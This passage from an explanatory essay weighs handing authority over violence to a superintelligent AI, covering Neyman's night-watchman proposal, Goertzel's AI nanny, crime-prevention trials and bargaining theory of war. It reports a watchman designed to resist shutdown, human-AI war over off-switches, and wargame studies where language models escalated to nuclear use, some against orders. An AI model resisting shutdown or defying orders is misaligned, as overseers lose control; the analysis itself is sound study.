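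Most people already accept some exceptions, such as quarantine for people who have done nothing wrong but might infect others. But quarantine is usually short, a test can show whether someone is infectious, and in many countries a court can review the order. Preventive detention for murder would lack these safeguards in the scenario, and no test can show whether someone will kill. Even someone who only wanted to minimise violations might hesitate if the authority had to detain nine harmless people to stop one murderer.

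The number of lives might also matter. Nozick left open whether constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". If so, they might permit a great deal of surveillance to stop someone from releasing a plague that would kill a billion people, but still forbid detaining innocent people to prevent ordinary murders. Anyone who takes this view has to decide how many lives are enough to override a constraint, and it is hard to explain why that number should be above or below the 600,000 a year that the authority would save.

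### Choosing one's own life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people with ordinary common sense should plan their own lives. A man's own way of living is best for him "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one. Mill thought judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. Others might guide a person along a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but Mill questioned what that person would then be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

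Mill would have accepted some of what the authority does. He held that society may use force to prevent people from harming others, and that an official who sees someone plainly preparing to commit a crime does not have to wait until it happens. But he warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier to commit. So he would have let the authority stop a man on his way to kill his brother, but would have had much less sympathy for breaking up a chess club because it might turn into a militia.

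Nozick's best-known thought experiment, the "experience machine", also concerns a life that someone else has arranged. Scientists could keep a man floating in a tank and stimulate his brain so that he felt he was writing a great novel or making a friend. He would choose his experiences from a large library and, once inside, believe they were real. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to enter, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

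Life under AI rule would be more like using Nozick's "result machine" than like life in the tank, because people's friends and novels would be real. The result machine brings about in the world whatever results a person would have produced. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. An AI authority would similarly make peace on people's behalf. Nobody would need to negotiate a ceasefire or talk a cousin out of revenge, so people would enjoy peace without having helped to make it.

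People's reactions to the experience machine may partly come from a preference for the life they already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about what their real lives were like, nearly half said they would rather stay. The same attachment to the familiar could make people refuse AI rule now and defend it after thirty years under it.

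Writers in the 2026 dispute over handover are more worried about whole societies. Teslo expects that people under a godlike AI would be comfortable but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. Once machines did all the work, people might also have little need for one another. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says that, for the first time, reducing human agency has become a stated goal of technology.

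Zhou (2026) is angrier in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. Zhou, a blogger whose daughter was about to be born, describes sitting through a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written and thinking, "I don't want this." He felt the same when he read Scott Alexander's proposal to let a godlike AI arrange the world. Zhou argues that nobody has a single, coherent will that an AI could carry out on their behalf, because each person, like each society, is a coalition of competing wills. No settlement can satisfy all of them, so he concludes that "a permanent peace means permanent losers" and that the losers are right to reject it.

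The Haitian Revolution offers some support for this. If an authority had stopped all armed force in 1790, it would have protected the slaveholders of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, from the enslaved people who rose up against them the following year. The authority might have freed the enslaved people itself, but they could not have forced it to.

An authority that only prevented killing, however, would still let the losers strike, publish pamphlets and try to win the next election. Every government that keeps the peace stops some people from using violence to get what they want, and Zhou's underlying objection is that under AI rule those people might never get another chance. Whether they would depends on how broad the AI's powers are and whether anyone could later change the regime. The authority in the scenario dissolves political parties, which would close off many of the peaceful options.

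Some people would also have more control over their own lives under the authority. A girl who cannot walk to school because two gangs are fighting over the road would have more choices in life if the AI cleared the road. Most people find meaning in their families, work, friends and religion. Few have ever had much influence on whether their country went to war, so they would not lose much by giving it up. This is a good reply in defense of an AI with narrow powers, but not of Alexander's godlike AI, which would decide far more than matters of violence.

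### Asking people

Hobbes imagined everyone agreeing to the bargain. Most Americans, at least, say that they would not. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, whom it selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported these results:

| What respondents said | Share |
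|---|---|
| They want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| They view an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| They reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| They would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| They want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

About two-thirds also rejected a carefree life like a pet's. Teslo points out that the questions described what the companies hope to achieve, not a disaster.

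Other surveys also find unease. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans", but only 41 per cent were very or extremely concerned. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* suggests that younger people may be more willing to be ruled by AI, though "government power" could mean anything from routine administration to military command.

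Polls like these are weak evidence of what people would choose if the offer were real. None of the Blue Rose results that Teslo lists concerns a choice between human government and fewer murders. Respondents had to imagine a superintelligent AI that nobody has seen, and some may have pictured a tyrant and others a helpful civil servant. Small changes in the question also seem to matter, since 68 per cent want humans to make all major decisions but only 59 per cent reject a world run by AI. With about 2,000 respondents, chance would usually shift a result by only about two percentage points, much less than this nine-point gap.

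The poll also left out the people with the most to gain. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and most of them live in far less danger than people in Port-au-Prince. People who are frightened enough may welcome harsh methods, as the high approval ratings for El Salvador's mass arrests suggest. The Blue Rose results still weaken the claim that everyone would agree to AI rule if they thought about it, since anyone who makes that claim now has to explain why so many people say the opposite.

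Hardly anyone consented to the government they already have. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the theory that people consent by staying in a country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. But an existing government that lacks its citizens' consent can still gain it or lose office. AI rule would remove that possibility for people alive now and for their children.

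For the same reason, a majority vote would give weaker authority to AI rule than to an ordinary law. Democracies let 51 per cent of voters bind the other 49 per cent partly because the losers can try again. Voters who chose AI rule would bind the minority, later generations and themselves, with no later vote to reverse the choice. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". On that view, even a unanimous vote could not give AI rule authority.

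Refusing AI rule also binds a minority. If 59 per cent of people vote against the authority, the other 41 per cent have to live without its protection, and some of them will be murdered. A society can later accept AI rule, but that will not help the people who die in the meantime. Letting each district decide would help with murder, because a city with a high murder rate could accept the cameras while its neighbours refused them. It would not work for Bostrom's easily made weapons, because someone could build one in any district that refused.

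Even a local vote might be unfair to the people harmed by its result. Suppose 80 per cent of a city's residents expect the authority to protect them, and the other 20 per cent, mostly young men in poor neighbourhoods, expect it to detain them. If the majority voted for the authority, they would be consenting mainly to what it did to the minority.

### What the developers say

The people who build AI may have more influence over whether AI rule happens than any voter, and several of them have said they do not want it. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, has denied sharing what Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls a "silent consensus" in favour of handover. Mowshowitz reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak also thinks humans should keep control. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, who runs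 OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Dario Amodei's refusal is the most disputed. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...".

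Read literally, that sentence rules out the exchange however many lives it would save. But Amodei also wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and voters could choose AI rule through such a process. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Preventing murder doesn't fit easily into either category, because it is as life-critical as any task, but a system that decided whom to detain would be governing.

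Critics doubt that the denial reflects what Amodei or his company thinks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams, who does not believe the denial, argues that support for handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and that the movement has a lot of influence at Anthropic. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The closest thing to an endorsement of handover that Mowshowitz found is the 2023 slide, and he doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

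All these companies have commercial reasons to reject handover in public, since it is so unpopular. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that bet on the machines have been the ones that succeeded. A company could sincerely oppose AI rule and still give its AI a little more authority each year to keep up.

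Barak is one of the few who say how humans might stay in charge. He would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and prevent any with dangerous aims from becoming powerful enough to threaten the world. But he thinks the present path leads to a rapid loss of control. He also thinks his plan would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and he does not know how to set or enforce one.

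## The case for peace without full AI rule

Some people think AI could help keep the peace without taking away a great deal of freedom, though those who accept the exchange and those who refuse it mostly agree that it couldn't. One proposal is to give an AI only the job of preventing large-scale violence and leave everything else to people. Another is to give AI no power to bind anyone and use it as a tool for checking that countries are keeping a treaty, helping negotiators or finding the men most likely to be involved in the next shooting.

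### The night watchman

Scott Alexander's Night Watchman, the fourth of his five forms of handover, is a narrow one. The alignment researcher Eric Neyman described his own version more than a year earlier in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Neyman wants an AI to do for countries roughly what Nozick's night-watchman state does for citizens, including breaking up any force strong enough to stop the AI.

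Neyman expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous even if its makers know how to align it. If many people have powerful AI, a few might use it to make a biological weapon. If only one country has it, a rival might start a nuclear war to avoid falling permanently behind. He would like the United States and China to agree on a watchman instead of racing each other.

Suppose the watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland. It tells the Russian government that the invasion will fail because the watchman is far stronger. Most governments would then give up, but if Russia carries on, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. The watchman also stops genocides and bioterrorist attacks, but Neyman leaves one-off murders to national governments.

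Invasion and genocide account for much of the recent killing in war. Russia's war against Ukraine and the massacres around El Fasher killed about 155,000 people in 2025, so a watchman that had prevented both would have prevented almost a quarter of the world's violent deaths. But Neyman thinks the agreement might need an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to persuade China to sign. He regrets this, and the exception would permit an invasion that could lead to war between two nuclear powers. If the negotiations had taken place in 2021, Russia might have asked for an exception for Ukraine.

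Neyman compares the negotiations to the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states managed to compromise even on the slave trade. Their compromise prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and the enslaved had no delegates. The major powers could likewise reach an agreement at the expense of people who have no representatives in the negotiations.

### The nanny

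The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested a much broader system years before. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and like Bostrom after him, he feared what small groups might do with it. He thought that people would become less and less able to monitor the danger themselves, and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly while it rewrote itself. A more modest machine seemed easier to build. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, and its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would keep the world safe while people worked out what to build next.

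The nanny would need access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and offline. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to factories, cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Besides blocking dangerous technology, it would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of food and housing. This broad role would give the nanny more control over daily life than the authority in the scenario has. Goertzel writes that he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he sees the nanny, like government, as something unpleasant that human nature makes necessary.

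Goertzel does include some limits. The nanny would be strongly disinclined to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This might protect most people, but it would do little for an unpopular minority that the majority wanted detained. The nanny would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a nanny that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

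Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, suggested that making the nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence, according to *nanny ai*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. Goertzel answers that a machine that hardly changes itself avoids the hardest of those problems. Neyman cannot give that answer, because his watchman has to keep improving itself to stay ahead of the AIs it polices. He instead assumes that researchers will already have solved most of the alignment problem.

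### How narrow is the task?

Invasions are hard to hide. Commercial satellites photographed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine months before February 2022. Other threats are easier to hide, and preventing them would mean watching and overruling many more people:

| To prevent | The AI must watch | The AI must be able to overrule |
|---|---|---|
| An invasion | Troops, tanks and ships | Governments and generals |
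| A surprise nuclear attack | Submarines, launch sites and military communications | The leaders of nuclear powers |
| A rival superintelligence | Data centres, chips and the training of AI models | Companies, scientists and the governments that support them |
| An engineered plague | Laboratories, orders for DNA and, if the methods become simple enough, garages | Researchers and suppliers, nearly all of them innocent |
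| A planned murder | Homes, private messages and friendships | Anyone |

Neyman guesses that detecting bioterrorism would be "ultimately not that hard", but does not explain how the watchman would do it. But in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think that containing one of Bostrom's easily made weapons could require extreme surveillance and restraint. An AI looking for such a weapon would have to search roughly the same garages and kitchens as one looking for murderers. The watchman's intrusiveness would therefore depend mainly on how easily people could hide the weapons, which its makers cannot know in advance.

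The search for rival AIs could spread in the same way. Training a powerful model now takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. If better methods let people train one on a few ordinary computers, the watchman would have to inspect offices and homes. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that people worried about AI have already turned philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers.

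Neyman's watchman would also do much more than stop armies. It would block early attempts to claim large parts of space, dictatorships that use AI to make themselves permanent, and extortion between countries. Neyman's example of extortion is an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. To prevent that, the watchman would have to follow diplomatic talks, tell threats from hard bargaining and sometimes forbid speech. To prevent permanent dictatorships, it would have to judge how governments treat their own citizens. Many people would welcome both protections, but they require more authority than keeping the peace does.

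A commenter on Neyman's post described another way the watchman's task could grow. Countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort, so if the watchman bans war, someone has to decide what happens when talks fail. On Earth, the rule might be that everyone keeps the property they have. But nobody owns most of space, so whoever wrote the watchman's rules would partly decide who got it.

The watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down, except through a procedure its makers had agreed on beforehand. Neyman suggests requiring a consensus of the major powers for a shutdown. A single major power could then keep the watchman in place against everyone else's wishes, and smaller countries would have no vote.

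The best defence of a watchman that sees a great deal is that it need not reveal or remember what it sees. Software could search a million messages for weapon designs and delete everything else, while a police officer reading the same messages would learn people's secrets. If people believed the software did this, they might worry less about gossip and blackmail, and speak more freely at home. Sparrow would still object that the watchman could keep or reveal what it sees if it chose. Neyman's partial answer is to divide the work, so that one system decides what to do, a second checks that the first is acting within its powers, and a third carries out the decision.

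### Inspectors and mediators

Neyman also describes weaker arrangements. In one, the watchman has to rely on diplomacy. In another, countries sign an ordinary treaty and inspect each other's AI training, and AI no longer rules anyone. Parekh goes further and expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, without any one or two of them in charge. So many powerful AIs could also give small groups the means to make biological weapons, the danger Neyman wanted the watchman to prevent.

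Monitoring for nuclear tests is a working example of AI used for inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not yet entered into force, but its organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions. Software sorts the signals into a list of probable events, and human analysts check the list. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their program NET-VISA, which works out the most probable cause of each set of signals, missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the existing software. It also found some that the analysts had missed. This monitoring requires no surveillance inside people's homes, and governments decide how to respond to a test.

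AI Futures' *AI 2040* (2026) would apply verification to AI itself. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public, and the plan includes measures for dealing with secret projects. The delay would give people time to decide what they want. But Teslo describes the plan as the most concrete account of handover, so it may only postpone AI rule.

There is less evidence that AI can mediate between enemies. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested an AI mediator on more than 5,700 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on political questions, and the AI drafted a statement that everyone might accept, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. But they were strangers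 discussing public policy, so the study doesn't show whether AI can mediate between people who have armies or dead relatives to avenge.

### Preventing murder without mass detention

Programmes against murder have been more thoroughly evaluated, and the best-known ones did not use AI. In the mid-1990s, police and researchers in Boston found that a small number of gang members were responsible for most killings of young people. Under Operation Ceasefire, officials called gang members to meetings with police, prosecutors, social workers and clergy. The gang members were told that if one of them killed someone, the authorities would pursue the whole gang for every offence they could find. Anyone who wanted to leave the gang was offered help. This method is called focused deterrence.

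Anthony Braga and colleagues (2001) found that the programme was associated with a 63 per cent fall in the monthly number of homicide victims aged 24 and under. They compared Boston with other cities, but could not assign the programme at random, and murder was falling across the United States at the time. In a later study of Oakland, California, Braga and other colleagues estimated that gun homicides fell by about 31 per cent relative to similar cities. Focused deterrence pressures some gang members for what others have done, which Nozick might dislike. But the police still need evidence of a crime, and anyone they arrest can go to court.

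A trial in Liberia tested therapy and cash, without threats, as ways to reduce crime. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan (2017) recruited 999 men in Monrovia, many of whom lived by theft or selling drugs, and assigned them by lottery to receive eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. In group therapy sessions, the men learned to control their anger and plan ahead, and practised behaving like respectable citizens in places such as shops and banks. Ten years later, drug selling, theft and robbery were about half as common among men who had received both as among those who had received neither. Therapy alone worked less well, and cash alone had little lasting effect.

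The combination cost about $530 per man. But the trial was too small to measure any effect on murder, and it relied mainly on what the men told interviewers.

In a Chicago trial that measured shootings, Monica Bhatt and colleagues (2024) randomly offered 2,456 men either an 18-month job with therapy or the services already available. Outreach workers had suggested some of the men, and an algorithm had picked others from police records. The men were in great danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the comparison group over 20 months.

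The programme had no statistically significant effect on its main measure of serious violence. Among the men whom outreach workers had suggested, however, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and the men were victims of these crimes 43 per cent less often. The improvement was greatest among those also rated high-risk by the algorithm, so people and software may choose better together than separately. A wrong prediction also does much less harm here than in preventive detention, because a man wrongly rated dangerous gets a job offer.

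### Too slow and too local

These programmes reach a few hundred or a few thousand people at a time, and they depend on officials to keep them going. Oakland let its programme weaken after 2019 and killings rose, though they also rose in many other American cities during the pandemic. Reaching the men most likely to kill in every violent city in the world could take decades. These programmes also can't stop a president from ordering an invasion. Inspectors can discover that a country is building a forbidden weapon, but someone then has to act, and countries can leave treaties.

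Defenders can answer that AI rule would not be quick either, because an AI would need years of testing before anyone should trust it with an army. Money is also less of an obstacle than it seems. At Bostrom's figure of $140 per person, fitting everyone with a surveillance tag would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. The same money would pay for therapy and cash for about two billion people at Liberian prices, or about 23 million at Chicago's prices of around $50,000 per man. A shortage of trained staff would probably limit the programmes long before that money ran out.

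The defenders' answer is weaker on great-power war. Better inspections might calm some fears and expose some cheating, but they cannot force a determined government to stop. Someone who finds this too risky could use a watchman to prevent great-power wars and ordinary programmes to reduce murder, as Neyman proposes.

### Most of the lives at a small part of the cost

The authority in the scenario would save about 594,000 people a year, so an alternative would have to save about 300,000 to save most of them. A watchman that prevented nine-tenths of deaths in state-based conflict and one-sided violence would save about 207,000 people a year at 2025 levels. To do so, it would have to prevent most civil wars, a task Neyman does not clearly assign to it. The remaining 90,000 would have to come from fewer murders. Latin America and the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa together have about 270,000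 murders a year, so a fall of one-third there would be enough. Oakland achieved nearly that for gun killings, but it had an American city's money and courts.

Reducing murder without mass surveillance could save enough lives to make full AI rule unnecessary. If the whole world had the homicide rate of Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, there would be about 344,000 fewer murders a year. Some governments in that region watch their citizens closely, but Japan has very little murder with nothing like the surveillance in the scenario. These figures don't include deaths from a possible nuclear war or engineered plague.

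Defenders of peace without full AI rule therefore have to show that violent countries could approach such low murder rates within a few decades, and that human diplomacy would prevent a catastrophe in the meantime. If they rely on a watchman instead of diplomacy, they have to show that it could find a hidden weapon without searching everyone's home.

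## Whether AI rule would prevent wars

An AI authority could prevent a war by changing a government's reasons for fighting or by taking away its weapons. Disarming a government requires far more power, so it matters why governments fight. The most influential account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He asked why governments fail to settle their disputes without fighting. War kills people and destroys property, as both sides know in advance, so whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it without a war.

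### The bargain that rivals miss

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war in which the winner takes everything. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect an average of $50 from the war, or $30 after subtracting the $20 cost. Any split that gives both sides more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting.

The same reasoning works when one side is stronger. Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A and B the fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning the $100, it would want at least $60 to keep the peace, and B would rather accept a small payment than fight. Being stronger gets A a better deal but does not by itself give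 it a reason to go to war.

The calculation assumes that leaders do not enjoy taking risks with their countries, and Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception. It also leaves out leaders who are willing to start wars because the harm will fall on other people. Among rational governments that are themselves harmed by war, Fearon finds three possible reasons for fighting: private information, promises that nobody can enforce, and prizes that nobody can divide.

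Private information matters because governments know things about their own forces that their rivals do not. If both sides are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

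Fearon illustrates the problem of promises with two gunslingers who, like Hobbes's two farmers, would rather live in peace than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. States are in this position when striking first gives a big advantage. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning the $100. Attacking is then worth $55 to each, so a stable peace would have to give them $110 in total.

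Fearon is less convinced that indivisible prizes cause wars. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but their countries could compensate the loser or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the problem in these cases, too, is whether each side will keep its promises. Two countries could toss a coin for a holy city, but the loser might still send in its army.

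### An inspector or a sheriff

An AI would need little power to reduce the problem of private information. In 1904 an AI inspector could have examined both armies and told the tsar his odds of winning without revealing Japan's plan. But both governments would have had to show it their secrets and believe that it was neutral.

An inspector would have more trouble judging whether a government was willing to fight. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders expected only bluster, because Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it was. An AI that read ministers' private messages might have learned that the warning was serious. Such monitoring would be very intrusive for a few hundred officials, but it would not require bugging anyone else's home.

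To enforce promises between two sides, the AI would have to be stronger than either, fast enough to undo the advantage of striking first, and certain to still be there in ten years. An AI with that much force would also make private information less important, since nobody would need to know which army would win if the AI won't let either win. It could even stop the leaders whom Fearon sets aside, such as a reckless president who ignores threats, by disabling his tanks before he could invade.

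This is a good argument for Eric Neyman's proposed night watchman, at least once it is in place. But much of the benefit comes from the AI's reliability. If governments suspected that the AI favoured their rivals or might abandon them, they would have a reason to hide weapons from it, and other governments would have a reason to strike before those weapons were ready.

### Civil wars and revolts

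The philosopher Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that civil wars usually account for most wars and most war casualties. In 2025, however, a war between states, Russia's war against Ukraine, caused most of the world's battle deaths.

Promises are especially hard to keep at the end of a civil war. Rebels who make peace usually have to give up their weapons and live under the government they were fighting, which can then arrest them. The political scientist Barbara Walter found in 1997 that negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Civil war settlements were much more likely to succeed when an outside power guaranteed the safety of both sides. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna estimated that peacekeepers reduced the risk of a war resuming by more than half.

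These studies come closest to testing Fearon's sheriff, but they concern human soldiers, mostly on missions that the fighters had accepted. An AI might be better at monitoring ceasefires and protecting disarmed rebels, but it could do this by consent and for a limited time, without becoming a ruler.

Preventing a civil war from starting is harder than keeping one from restarting. A militia's rifles and pick-up trucks are much easier to hide than a tank division. To catch a militia early, the AI would have to watch villages, phone calls and young men's movements, as it would to prevent murders. It would also have to decide what to do about the government. Disarming only the rebels would protect oppressive rulers, as it would have protected the slaveholders of Saint-Domingue, and could make it easier for governments to kill their own citizens.

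Some people would probably rebel against the AI itself. Fearon points out that small groups sometimes fight wars they expect to lose in order to show that they are hard to subjugate, as the Finns did against the Soviet Union and the Chechens did against Russia. People under AI rule might fight for the same reason, hoping to end preventive detention or get the cameras removed. Fighting for this reason makes sense only if the AI would lose something it cared about by crushing them.

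Goldstein says that bargaining theory does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, since people do not negotiate with ants. An authority that powerful could end most revolts quickly, but the rebels would have nothing to bargain with, and its values alone would determine how many of them it killed. A weaker authority would have more reason to compromise, but it could also end up in a long war.

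### War on the way to AI rule

Even if an established AI authority kept the peace, building it might start a war. Suppose two states dispute $100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps the money for all the years that remain. One state has a 50 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year, because its rival is building a superintelligence. Fighting now is worth $480 to the declining state, which is half of $1,000 minus the $20 cost of war. If it waits, its rival can give it the whole $100 this year, but a war over the remaining $900 would then be worth only $70 to it, so its rival need offer no more than that for those years. Waiting is therefore worth at most $170, and the declining state does better to attack now.

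The rival would promise more than $70 to avoid the attack, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that in such cases the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

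In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) proposes that every state sign a treaty that would, among other things, seek to prevent an attack on an emerging superintelligence. But a treaty is another promise, and the problem is that nobody can enforce promises. Draper also concedes that the treaty could not control non-state groups.

If the major powers built the authority together, as Neyman hopes, none of them would have to fear that a rival controlled it. But they would still have to give up their power to resist it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more. A government asked to give an AI control of its missiles could reasonably have the same worry, since it could not take back control if the AI changed the terms.

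Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs with conflicting goals and about equal capabilities are more likely to go to war than bargaining theory would suggest. One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. AI companies test their systems, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of military victory from a test score. Some people may also feel certain that humans would win because they assume AIs will always be docile.

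Another reason is that the balance of power would keep shifting. AI systems tend to improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may also learn to improve themselves. Even a compromise could shift the balance. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would immediately become weaker, and humans who gave up the switch would lose much of their ability to enforce the rest of the deal.

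Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein gives an example in which each side receives 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best to hold back if it expects the other to, and to fight without limits otherwise. If an AI had no cities or civilians, the two sides could not limit the war by agreeing to spare each other's.

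None of this would apply to an AI that shared human aims or was overwhelmingly strong. But during a handover, people might not know whether they had such an AI. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, letting AIs take part in democratic politics and capping how capable they become. The cap might prevent a war with AI, but it would also keep any AI too weak to be the sheriff.

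Humans might also fight one another over whether to accept the new rulers. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a conflict over "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. The Cosmists would want to build them even if they came to dominate humanity. The Terrans would think the danger too great and attack before the machines were finished, because afterwards it would be too late. De Garis expected billions of deaths because the war would be fought with late twenty-first-century weapons.

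De Garis offered little evidence for that number, but the Terrans' timing follows Fearon's logic. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. Few of them might be willing to fight to prevent it, but a nuclear-armed government that agreed with them could start a war without their help.

### AI systems in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they control simulated countries. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024), used five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute. All five models escalated conflicts in ways hard to predict. They tended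 to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 with twelve newer models. Some of them launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

The most alarming results come from Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models went at least this far in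 the following shares of their games:

| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Adding a deadline raised the share of games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons from 17 per cent to 100 per cent.

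The game's rules partly explain this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Models trying to win therefore had a reason to escalate that real leaders, whose cities would be destroyed, do not have. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

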